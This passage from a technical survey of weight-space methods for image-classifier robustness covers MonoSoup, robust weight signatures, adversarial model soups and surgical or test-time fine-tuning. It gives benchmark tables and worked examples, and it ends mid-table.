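Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the photographs in DomainNet and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art of the same classes:

| Method | Photographs | Mean of four shifts |
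|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.0 | 34.5 |
| L2-SP | 81.5 | 36.2 |
| TPGM | 82.7 | 36.9 |
| FTP | 82.2 | 37.6 |
| DiGraP | 82.2 | 38.0 |

L2-SP, which uses a single penalty for the whole network, achieves half of DiGraP's gain under shift. The main comparison leaves out WiSE-FT, so it is unclear how much DiGraP would improve on ordinary interpolation.

Even a uniform penalty on the weights does not treat all directions within a layer alike. The theory behind TRACER shows this for a simplified linear model, in which one grid of weights W produces the image vector. Let W* be the solution fitted to the new task, and consider one direction among the input features, with total squared strength s in the fine-tuning images. According to the formula that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues derive, a penalty of strength μ on the distance from W₀ leads, along that direction, to

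[μ/(s + μ)] · W₀ + [s/(s + μ)] · W*

This is interpolation with α = s/(s + μ). If μ = 1, a direction with s = 9 moves nine tenths of the way to the new solution, and a direction with s = 0.25 moves only a fifth of the way. Directions that never occur in the fine-tuning images keep their original weights. The formula from Asadollahzadeh and colleagues gives each direction a definite coefficient, although they describe the result as a blend of all directions without clear structure.

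Penalizing changes in the model's outputs gives α = 1/(1 + μ) for every direction that the images contain. In this linear model, WiSE-FT with the same α would produce identical weights. CLIP is not linear, so the equivalence there is at best approximate.

### MonoSoup: strong and weak directions in one update

MonoSoup, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, also treats directions within a layer differently from one another, but it needs no images and uses only the weight update of a single fine-tuned model.

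The method begins with singular value decomposition, which splits any grid of numbers into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one update like those used in model editing, where v is the pattern it detects and u is the vector it adds. Every u and v has length 1, and the patterns are perpendicular. The singular value σ gives the strength of the response, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The update's energy, which is the sum of the squared entries in ΔW, equals the sum of the squared singular values. A piece with a singular value of 4 therefore has 16 times as much energy as one with a singular value of 1.

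MonoSoup divides the pieces into a strong group, ΔW_high, and a weak group, ΔW_low. To decide how many belong to the strong group, it computes the effective rank,

k = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

and converts it to a whole number. The sum is the same entropy that *DaWin* applies to predictions. Ten equal singular values have an effective rank of 10, whereas ten values of which one is far larger than the rest have an effective rank close to 1. The edited layer is then

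W = W₀ + λ_high · ΔW_high + λ_low · ΔW_low

Two quantities determine λ_low. One compares the strongest piece in the weak group with the strongest piece overall:

ρ = (σ_{k+1} / σ₁)²

The other, written c here, is the square root of the weak group's share of the energy:

c = ‖ΔW_low‖ / ‖ΔW‖

They combine as

λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ) · c

An equivalent form is 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − c), so the weak group keeps most of its update if either ρ or c is close to 1, and loses almost all of it if both are close to 0. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues derive the formula from a few requirements, such as that λ_low should equal ρ when c = 0 and c when ρ = 0. They also assume the simplest smooth interaction between ρ and c. This derivation doesn't guarantee better accuracy, which only experiments can establish.

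The strong group's coefficient, λ_high, is consistently larger than λ_low. In a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, the gap averaged about 0.35 and varied from layer to layer.

As an invented example, take a layer whose update has the singular values 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They add up to 8, so the pᵢ are 0.5 and four times 0.125. The entropy is

0.5 · ln 2 + 4 · 0.125 · ln 8 = ln 4

and the effective rank is exactly 4. The first four pieces form the strong group and the last one forms the weak group. (Splitting equal values is arbitrary, but they keep the arithmetic short.) Then ρ = (1/4)² = 0.0625. The total energy is 16 + 4 = 20, of which the weak group has 1, so c = √(1/20) ≈ 0.224. This gives

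λ_low = 0.0625 + 0.9375 · 0.224 ≈ 0.27

With a plausible λ_high of 0.7, the edited update has singular values of 2.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.27. WiSE-FT would multiply all five original singular values by the same number.

In another version of MonoSoup, the user sets a threshold R, and the strong group consists of the fewest pieces that hold at least that share of the energy. With R = 0.8, the first piece in the example is enough, since 16/20 = 0.8. The other four are then weak, so c rises to 0.447 and λ_low to 0.48.

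Neither version requires training. Processing ViT-B/32 took about three seconds on an A100 GPU.

### Results on ImageNet and natural shifts

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested MonoSoup on the 70 versions of ViT-B/32 mentioned above. Fine-tuning started from a CLIP model whose last layer was already trained on ImageNet. That starting model had 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 46.2% under shift. The table shows four of the 70 models. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy over the five natural shifts.

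| Method | Best model under shift | Worst model under shift | Best model on ImageNet | Worst model on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 78.1 / 50.7 | 76.5 / 36.7 | 80.4 / 48.0 | 75.0 / 38.6 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 78.1 / 51.5 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 78.0 / 45.8 |
| LiNeS | 78.3 / 51.6 | 78.1 / 41.3 | 80.5 / 49.1 | 77.3 / 45.0 |
| MonoSoup, automatic | 78.2 / 50.9 | 78.0 / 42.8 | 80.3 / 48.9 | 77.4 / 45.2 |
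| MonoSoup, R = 0.8 | 78.3 / 51.6 | 78.6 / 44.2 | 80.0 / 50.0 | 77.8 / 46.5 |

MonoSoup helps most when fine-tuning did the most damage. The model with the lowest accuracy under shift gains 6.1 points from the automatic version and 7.5 points with R = 0.8, while the model with the highest gains less than a point from either.

WiSE-FT is more accurate than automatic MonoSoup under shift for all four models, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but less accurate on ImageNet for three of them. WiSE-FT had an advantage because the researchers chose its α using accuracy on the shifted test sets. With R = 0.8, MonoSoup still beats WiSE-FT under shift for three of the four models, though one of those leads is less than 0.1 points.

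The automatic version has nothing to tune, but its accuracy under shift is 0.7 to 1.4 points lower than with R = 0.8. On a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on ImageNet, it raised accuracy under shift from 55.9% to 56.1%, while R = 0.8 raised it to 56.7%. However, the choice of 0.8 involves some hindsight, since it lies in the range that did best in the researchers' own tests.

Model soups are still ahead on ImageNet. Averaging all 70 models gives 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 51.4% under shift. A greedy soup, which keeps only models that improve validation accuracy, gives 81.0% and 50.7%. MonoSoup matches the soups under shift only if it starts from the model that does best under shift, and finding that model requires training all 70 and testing them on shifted images. If it starts from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, automatic MonoSoup gets 80.3% and 48.9%, both lower than the greedy soup's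 results.

Another comparison uses models fine-tuned directly from zero-shot CLIP:

| Method | Fine-tuned models needed | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| LiNeS, a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 1 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| MonoSoup on the average of two models | 2 | 79.0 | 53.8 |
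| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
| Average of all models | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |

Here MonoSoup is 6.4 points better than plain fine-tuning under distribution shift, and WiSE-FT is 5.8 points better. Most of the gain therefore comes from moving back toward the original weights, and choosing how far to move in each direction adds 0.6 points.

In the table above, MonoSoup on two models is 2.9 points more accurate than Model Stock under shift and 0.8 points less accurate on ImageNet. The researchers also compared the two methods on all six pairs of the four models in the previous table. There, MonoSoup was better on ImageNet for every pair, by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but better under shift for only two.

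MonoSoup can also be combined with WiSE-FT. Averaged over the 70 models, interpolating between the original model and the MonoSoup version gave better combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and under shift than interpolating between the original and the plain fine-tuned model. This held on each of the five shifts, and the accuracy curves also lay above those for LiNeS. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues plot these results but do not state the size of the gain.

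### Removing the weak directions

Discarding the weak group would be simpler than MonoSoup, and earlier work gave good reasons to try it. In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo (2025) compressed weight updates to a tenth of their size by keeping only the strongest directions, and retained 99% of the original accuracy. The updates came from models fine-tuned on separate small tasks, and researchers have often treated the weaker directions in such updates as noise.

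Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues obtained the same result on 20 small tasks, including MNIST and the classification of cars. Keeping only 5% of the singular values in each layer gave about the same average accuracy as keeping all of them. When they did this to models fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy fell both on ImageNet and under the five natural shifts, even with 95% of the energy kept. (An appendix speaks of keeping 95% of the singular values, which would be a much milder cut, since the smallest values carry very little energy.)

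A finding from small tasks may not hold on a large one. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes may spread useful changes over many more directions than learning ten digits does, so a low-energy change isn't necessarily noise.

The weak directions are part of the fine-tuning update, and deleting them resets the layer to its original weights in those directions. They therefore don't store the original model's knowledge, although the conference summary of *Model Soups Need Only One Ingredient* describes them as "faint changes that quietly preserve the model's original, more general knowledge". If deleting them lowers accuracy under shift, the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning learned something there that also helps on sketches and renditions.

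Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues base their interpretation partly on how closely each model's internal representation of ImageNet-A images matches the original model's, measured by centered kernel alignment. For the model that did worst under shift, similarity in the last block was 0.67 after fine-tuning, about the same with only the strong group, and 0.71 with MonoSoup. A model with only the weak group was the most similar to the original, and did better under shift but worse on ImageNet. However, the weak group is by construction a small change, and a model whose weights have barely changed will resemble the original whatever the direction of the change. A fair control would shrink the whole update to the weak group's energy, as WiSE-FT does with a small α.

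Truncation also tests only one extreme, with the strong group at full strength and the weak group at zero, so it doesn't show how much of the weak group is best to keep when the strong group shrinks too. The tests of MonoSoup's formula on ViT-L/14 are more informative about this. Setting λ_low from ρ alone preserved accuracy on ImageNet but brought little improvement under shift. Setting it from c alone helped weaker models under shift but sometimes lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Using both gave the best accuracy under shift without lowering accuracy on ImageNet.

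None of the image results in this section come from ImageNet-C. The tests of LiNeS, Model Stock and MonoSoup used the five natural shifts or other classification tasks, and the comparison of projection methods used DomainNet. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues claim robustness only under natural shifts. The weak directions may well matter less, or more, for blurred or noisy images. This would be easy to check, because the edit takes seconds and the fine-tuned models are public. Robust weight signatures, covered in "Adding corruption robustness as a difference between weights", address corrupted images directly.

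## Adding corruption robustness as a difference between weights

Interpolation can increase robustness to corrupted images as well as limit how much of it is lost. If the second model was trained on blurred or noisy images, moving the first model's weights toward the second's should make the first model more robust. *Robust Weight Signatures* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2023) stores the robustness to each type of corruption as a separate weight update, which a user can add to a classifier and later remove.

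### Separating robustness from ordinary training

The method starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, θ_init. Cai and colleagues train one copy on the clean images of a dataset, which gives θ_std. They train another copy on the same images with a corruption c, such as fog, which gives θ_c. The two weight updates are

v_base = θ_std − θ_init

v_c = θ_c − θ_init

Both updates contain what the network had to learn about the dataset's classes. To isolate the part that deals with the corruption, Cai and colleagues remove from v_c its projection on v_base, the part that points along the clean update:

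k = (v_c · v_base) / ‖v_base‖²

RWS_c = v_c − k · v_base

They call the remainder a robust weight signature. By default they keep only its first five layers, and add these to the clean model with a strength α:

θ_patch = θ_std + α · RWS_c

Suppose a network has two weights, with v_base = (4, 2) and v_c = (5, 5). Since v_c · v_base = 30 and ‖v_base‖² = 20, k = 1.5. The projection is (6, 3), and the signature is (5, 5) − (6, 3) = (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to the clean update v_base. At α = 1, the patched model is at θ_init + (3, 4), while the model trained on corrupted images is at θ_init + (5, 5). Cai and colleagues describe varying α as interpolating between the clean and robust models, but this is exact only if k = 1.

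They also tried the plain difference θ_c − θ_std, but it worked badly, especially when they added several differences together. They suspect that clean and corruption-trained models lie further apart, or are less linearly connected, than a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy. Another possible reason is that the plain difference equals RWS_c + (k − 1) · v_base. If k were 0.75 for four corruptions, adding all four differences would subtract a quarter of the clean update four times, removing all of it, and the model would lose what it had learned about the classes.

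Starting the two models from the same random weights did not produce usable signatures, so the models must share more than their initialization. This agrees with the finding of Frankle and colleagues that networks must share part of their training to be linearly connected. Training a clean model first and then continuing on corrupted images also worked, but the resulting signatures transferred less well to other datasets.

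### Accuracy with a known corruption

Cai and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and small images. They used 19 corruptions at severity 5. The table gives mean percentage accuracy on the corrupted images at α = 1.

| Model | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
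|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 65.4 | 36.8 | 23.6 | 29.7 |
| Clean model with the matching signature | 84.9 | 58.8 | 44.7 | 52.8 |
| One model trained on all 19 corruptions | 84.3 | 57.0 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| A separate model for each corruption | 89.0 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 56.0 |

The signatures raise accuracy by 19 to 23 points. The gains are largest where the clean model does worst. For ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy rises from 8.0% to 46.2% on impulse noise (stray black, white or coloured pixels) but only from 57.8% to 60.5% on JPEG compression.

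These results assume that the user always knows which of the 19 corruptions an image has and adds the right signature. The model trained on all 19 works without this information and still comes within 2 points of these results for VGG-16 and 5 points for ResNet-50, but it is 3 to 9 points less accurate than the clean model on clean images. Cai and colleagues measure the patched classifier's clean accuracy after removing the signature, so it matches the clean model's.

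A simpler alternative would be to store two complete models, one trained on clean images and one on all the corruptions, and switch between them. The user would only need to know whether an image is corrupted, not how. On CIFAR-10 this would give 92.6% accuracy on clean images and 84.3% on corrupted ones, almost the same as with the signatures.

The comparison with the clean model also needs care, because Cai and colleagues train each signature on the same corruption they test it on, which Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to do. The gains show that a few layers can store a defence against a known corruption, but they are weak evidence of robustness to unanticipated ones.

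In VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the first five layers hold more than 65% of the signature's norm. This figure appears to be relative to the size of each layer's ordinary weights, so these layers may not hold most of the absolute change. Signatures for different corruptions also differ most in the early layers. Keeping all the signature's layers instead of five lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 1.0 to 9.5 points and raised ResNet-50's by 0.8.

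Early layers have few weights, so the signatures take up little space. A clean VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 with 19 signatures takes 101 megabytes, compared with 1,178 for 20 complete models. Storing the signatures with 16 bits per weight instead of 32 reduces this to 80 megabytes and lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the four experiments. With 8 bits, accuracy falls by more than 5 points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

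### Strength and combinations

The best α depends on how severe the corruption is. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest with α at 0.9 or 1 for severity 5, but with α at 0.6 for severity 3. Clean accuracy fell gradually as α rose. To choose the best α, one therefore has to know the type of corruption, such as fog, and roughly how severe it is.

Cai and colleagues also added four signatures at once, for motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog and contrast. They could make a model better at some of these corruptions than others by changing the four coefficients, and they report minimal loss on clean images and on other corruptions. Their motivation is that photographs can have several corruptions together, but the results appear to cover one corruption at a time. Their tables don't include a model with all 19 signatures added, so they don't show whether one fixed patch would work when the corruption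 is unknown.

### Choosing the right patch

Cai and colleagues expect that a classifier could choose the signature automatically, and that its mistakes would do little harm because robustness to one corruption often helps with similar ones. Their measurements partly support this, since signatures for related corruptions, such as two kinds of noise, point in similar directions. But training on one corruption can reduce accuracy on an unrelated one.

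*AR2* (2025), which repairs networks by further training instead of weight arithmetic, found that networks repaired for one ImageNet-C corruption kept or improved their robustness to another in 138 of 210 cases. They became less robust in the other 72, so a wrong choice can do harm.

Shaffee and Reda (2026), in *RobuMTL*, built a system that chooses which weight update to use for an image. Their network handles several tasks at once, such as outlining objects and estimating the orientation of surfaces. They train a low-rank update for each of six conditions (clean, rain, snow, fog, noise and blur), and a classifier with fewer than 50,000 parameters identifies an image's condition with 94.4% accuracy. The classifier most often has trouble telling light snow from a clean image.

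Performance depends heavily on how the system combines the updates. Compared with separate models for each task, trained on the same mixture of conditions, Shaffee and Reda's network was 5.7% worse when it averaged the chosen updates equally and 1.5% better when it weighted them by the classifier's scores. For pictures with both rain and fog, combining all six updates was barely better than using only the one with the highest score. *GaRA-SAM* (2025) tested low-rank updates to the Segment Anything model, which outlines objects. The best rank varied with the corruption, and picking the best rank for each image gave better results than picking one for each corruption type.

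Shaffee and Reda's updates have low ranks in the early layers and higher ranks in later ones, whereas the signature Cai and colleagues found in VGG-16 is limited to five early layers. Shaffee and Reda's network did worse under snow, noise and blur when the early ranks were too large. It is a transformer with different tasks, so the early concentration in VGG-16 may not be general. *LARV* (2026) reports that shrinking early-layer updates improved accuracy under seven corruptions, but those updates came from merging models for different tasks. Early layers could need little change for a new task but a lot to cope with noise.

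### Soups of adversarially trained models

*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) gets robustness to corruptions without training on them. It uses adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image. The size of the change is limited. An ℓ∞ limit applies to the largest change in any pixel value, an ℓ1 limit to the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ2 limit to the square root of the sum of their squares.

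Croce and colleagues first train a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet against ℓ∞ changes. They fine-tune copies of it against ℓ2 changes, against ℓ1 changes and on ordinary images. The four models θ₁ to θ₄ then form a soup,

θ_w = Σᵢ wᵢθᵢ, with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Some weights wᵢ can be negative, so a soup may lie outside the region between the four models. The shared starting model has to be robust already, because brief adversarial fine-tuning doesn't work well from an ordinary classifier.

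Changing the weights smoothly trades one kind of robustness for another. On CIFAR-10, the best soup of three models withstood all three kinds of attack on 42.0% of the images. A model trained against all three together reached 47.2%, but changing its balance between them would require retraining.

To find soups for shifted images, Croce and colleagues tried 460 combinations of weights on 1,000 labelled images from each test set. They report the best soup for each set, and a single soup with the highest average over all of them. These are some of the accuracies:

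| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6 | 64.5 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 30.5 |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 76.9 | 55.4 | 12.4 | 55.8 | 40.1 | 59.5 |
| AdvProp | 83.4 | 70.4 | 34.8 | 53.0 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| Single soup | 82.5 | 66.8 | 34.3 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 38.5 |
| Best soup for each set | 82.3 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 56.4 | 40.7 | 67.0 |

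The last column is for images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, where the shape determines the correct label. AdvProp trains one network on clean and adversarial images together, with separate normalization layers for each.

The adversarially trained model is 9 points worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, yet soups that include it are better than both. The single soup gains 2.4 points on ImageNet-C over ordinary training and loses almost nothing on clean ImageNet. Its weights stay fixed, whereas the signatures of Cai and colleagues must be removed for clean images. AdvProp is more accurate than either kind of soup on ImageNet-C, and it doesn't require knowing the type of shift.

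Choosing a soup for each set requires a sample of correctly labeled shifted images, but in a separate test about 100 were enough to find a good soup. The result for conflicting cues is probably a little too high, because Croce and colleagues used all 1,280 test images to choose the soup. The best soups for this set gave the ordinary model a weight of −0.4, the lowest value tried. The researchers suggest that moving away from the ordinary model in this way reduces the soup's reliance on texture.

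On ImageNet-C, the model fine-tuned on ordinary images had a weight of 0.8 or 1. Its weight shrank as the corruption became more severe, which matches the larger α that Cai and colleagues needed at severity 5. The lost weight went to the ℓ1 model for pixelated images and to the ℓ∞ model for JPEG compression. Croce and colleagues chose one soup for all of ImageNet-C, but they point out that a separate soup for each corruption and severity could do better.

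### Transfer to other datasets and larger models

Training a model on every corruption takes a lot of compute when the dataset is large, so it would be useful to learn a signature on a small dataset and reuse it on a large one. Cai and colleagues tried this with VGG-16. The table shows mean accuracy on corrupted images.

| Signatures from | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | Tiny-ImageNet model |
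|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 36.8 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 55.7 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 58.6 | 33.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 71.4 | 44.9 | 44.3 |

Signatures transfer between the two CIFAR datasets with little loss, and between CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet with much more. On full ImageNet, signatures from Tiny-ImageNet raised a VGG-16's accuracy on corrupted images from 11.1% to 17.5%, while training on corrupted ImageNet images with the same amount of computation gave 14.5%. Transferring signatures therefore works better here when computation is limited, but the patched model still misclassifies more than four fifths of the corrupted images.

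*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) applies this idea to another kind of robustness, to rounding a network's weights to 3 bits each. The method subtracts the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model from those of a model trained with rounding, then adds the difference to a model for another task. It raised accuracy by up to 60% in tests on 14 pretrained networks and more than 30 image and text tasks. The paper also offers a theory of when such transfer works.

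Let ρ_R be the update that the receiving model would have learned for itself, and ρ_D the borrowed one. Assume that the receiving model's error grows with the squared distance from ρ_R. The best multiple of ρ_D is then the projection of ρ_R on it, and it recovers a fraction

cos²γ

of the possible improvement, where γ is the angle between the two updates. At 60 degrees this is a quarter. The theory also explains why the full borrowed update sometimes lowered accuracy, while a multiple chosen on validation images rarely did.

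The angle in this formula gives more importance to directions in which the error changes quickly, and Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters. Their signatures for the same corruption on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet have ordinary cosines of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, whose squares are 0.09 to 0.25. Yet the CIFAR-10 signatures improved the Tiny-ImageNet model by 8.7 points, which is 42% of the 20.7 points it gained from its own signatures. The comparison is rough because the theory describes error on a smooth scale, not accuracy, but ordinary angles between weights seem to underestimate how well robustness transfers.

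The closest test on large recent models comes from robotics. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study policies that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. An attacker can make such a policy fail by placing a printed pattern in the camera's view. The researchers fine-tune a policy's image encoder against these patterns on one set of tasks, subtract its weights from before this fine-tuning, and add the difference to a policy for other tasks. They use no projection. The robust encoder starts from the task-trained one, so the subtraction already removes the ordinary training.

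The table gives success rates in simulation on two sets of tasks, Goal and Long, with and without patterns in both camera views. The updates come from two other sets, Spatial and Object.

| Update added | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
| Spatial | 93.0 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mean of Spatial and Object | 94.6 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
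| Mean, multiplied by 1.35 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| Sum of Spatial and Object | 86.4 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 54.4 |

A single borrowed update provides most of the improvement. Averaging two made the result worse because they are nearly perpendicular (their cosine is 0.09), and the mean of two perpendicular updates is about 30% shorter than either. Zhang and colleagues rescale the mean to the average length of the two updates, whereas Model Stock shortens an average further when the updates point in different directions. Performance on clean images stays high with the update in place, which is a stricter test than removing a signature before processing clean images.

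The protection is weaker when the attacker designs new patterns against the patched policy, with the success rate falling to 81.2% on Goal and 46.6% on Long. On a physical robot arm, printed patterns cut the average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the borrowed updates raised it to 45.8%.

The updates also protect only against the kinds of attack covered in their training. In an older version of the robot model, updates trained against one type of pattern raised the success rate on Goal from 0% to 59.2% under that attack, but only to 2.0% under a different type. With updates from a broader training method, the success rates under the two attacks were 72.4% and 71.8%.

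## Which layers carry robustness

Cai and colleagues needed only the first five layers of a robust weight signature to make VGG-16 much more accurate on corrupted images. One could conclude that a network's early layers carry its robustness to corruptions. That could mean that training for robustness changes those layers' weights a lot, that new weights in those layers are enough to make a fragile network robust, or that the layers are necessary, so a robust network loses its robustness if someone alters them or restores their old weights.

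A layer can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if two layers can each filter out noise, new weights in either one are sufficient, so neither layer is necessary. Most experiments only test whether a layer is sufficient, by training it or copying it from another model.

### Surgical fine-tuning

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for the best part of a network to train when the images change. They started with a network trained on a large dataset, then fine-tuned one block of neighbouring layers on a small labelled sample of the new images, keeping the other layers frozen. For corrupted CIFAR-10, the sample had 1,000 images. Unlike WiSE-FT, this method uses labelled examples of the shift and aims only for accuracy on the new images.

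The best block depended on the kind of shift. The table gives accuracy on the new images, in percent.

| Dataset | What changes | Best block | No adaptation | All layers | Best block only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | First | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | First | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Subgroups within classes | Middle | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
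| Entity-30 | Subgroups within classes | Middle | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Label k becomes 9 − k | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer predicts the bird | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Gender no longer predicts hair colour | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

After a change of subgroup, for instance, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables. The pattern is intuitive, since blur alters pixels but not the features that identify a dog, so the network mainly has to correct its first layers, whereas flipping the labels changes only what the final scores should be.

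On ImageNet-C, however, training all the layers gained 32.5 points and training only the first block gained 33.4. This is good evidence that training only the first block is enough, but weak evidence that it is much better than training all of them. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of training only the first block shrank as the number of training images grew.

Under natural shifts, the best layers to train differed between datasets. With a CLIP ViT-B/16 on tissue images from a new hospital, training only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training all layers. On satellite images from new places and times, training the embedding layer gained only half a point. Training the last three blocks worked best there, reaching 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hospital images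 differ mainly in lighting, and the satellite images in the shape and spacing of buildings.

### Why training one layer can beat training all of them

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Take a network with two layers,

f(x) = vᵀσ(Bx)

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a corruption turns every image x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. If the corruption halves the brightness of every pixel, doubling the weights in B is enough.

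Changing v may not help. If the entries of Bx are all positive and A flips their signs, σ outputs only zeros, and no choice of v can recover the image from those zeros.

The situation reverses if the images stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by a number t. Multiplying v by t then solves the problem, but changing B may not. For example, if t = −1 and the weights in v are positive, the network would need to produce a negative output, which it can't do because σ is never negative.

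This explains why training the right layer can be enough, but not why training it alone should be better than training both. To explain the advantage of training one layer, Lee and colleagues prove a theorem about networks without σ. They construct a shift in which training only the first layer reaches zero error on the new data with high probability, while training both layers never does. This happens because a small sample doesn't cover everything the network has already learned.

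An invented example shows how this happens. Let the correct output be x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. The original images never contain x₃, so a network with v = 1 and first-layer weights b = (1, 1, 0) is always right about them. The new images can contain all three features, but the fine-tuning sample happens to have only examples of x₁ and x₃. The three possible results are:

| | v | b | Learned output |
|---|---|---|---|
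| Original | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ |
| First layer trained | 1 | (1, 1, 3) | x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ |
| Both layers trained | 1.78 | (0.56, 1, 1.69) | x₁ + 1.78x₂ + 3x₃ |

Both trained networks fit the sample perfectly. When both layers train, v grows to help with x₃, and the weight on x₁ shrinks to compensate. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no training example involves it, so the larger v makes the network wrong about x₂. (With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, which determines the numbers in the last row.)

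A larger sample would include x₂ and remove the problem, which is consistent with the shrinking advantage on CIFAR-10-C. The theorem is about forgetting with little data, so it applies to whichever layer needs no change and doesn't imply that the first layer is special.

### Adapting without labels

Lee and colleagues also adapted networks using only unlabelled test images. They used MEMO, which makes altered copies of each image and adjusts the weights to make the average prediction over the copies more confident. One can restore the original weights after every image or adapt online, keeping each change and building on it.

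| What adapts | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block (first two for CIFAR-10-C) | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All layers | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |

Adapting the first block online raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.5% to 49.0%, whereas adapting all the layers online ruined the model. (The unadapted model's 46.5% is far above the 18.2% in the earlier table, so the two ImageNet-C tests are not comparable.) But when the model was reset after every image, adapting all the layers gave the best accuracy on both datasets. The advantage of adapting only the first block is therefore that the model stays stable as changes accumulate.

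The collapse to 1.8% is also poor evidence that the later layers hold the model's robustness. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse with TPT, which adjusts only a few learnable tokens in the text prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at around 3%. A model that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its errors whichever parameters it updates.

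The best layers to adapt can also depend on the training objective. In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) adapted one block at a time in a ResNet-18 with four blocks. They used two objectives that need no labels, including pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's own predictions as correct answers. The best block varied with the shift and sometimes with the objective. On a selection of shifts where the choice of block mattered most, adapting the best block gave an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 43.5% for the worst block and 53.6% for all blocks together.

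These figures show that picking a block at random is risky, though finding the best one required labels. They are also evidence against treating the best block as the location of robustness. Changing the objective leaves the original network and the images unchanged, so it can't move anything already stored in the network.

Another approach selects layers by type instead of depth. At test time, Tent, SAR and DeYO adapt only the normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network. TPS, by contrast, adjusts the text vectors for the class names, after the image encoder has finished. Huang and colleagues compared them on CLIP ViT-B/16:

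| Method | What adapts | Mean of four natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| SAR | Normalization layers | 57.5 | 31.6 |
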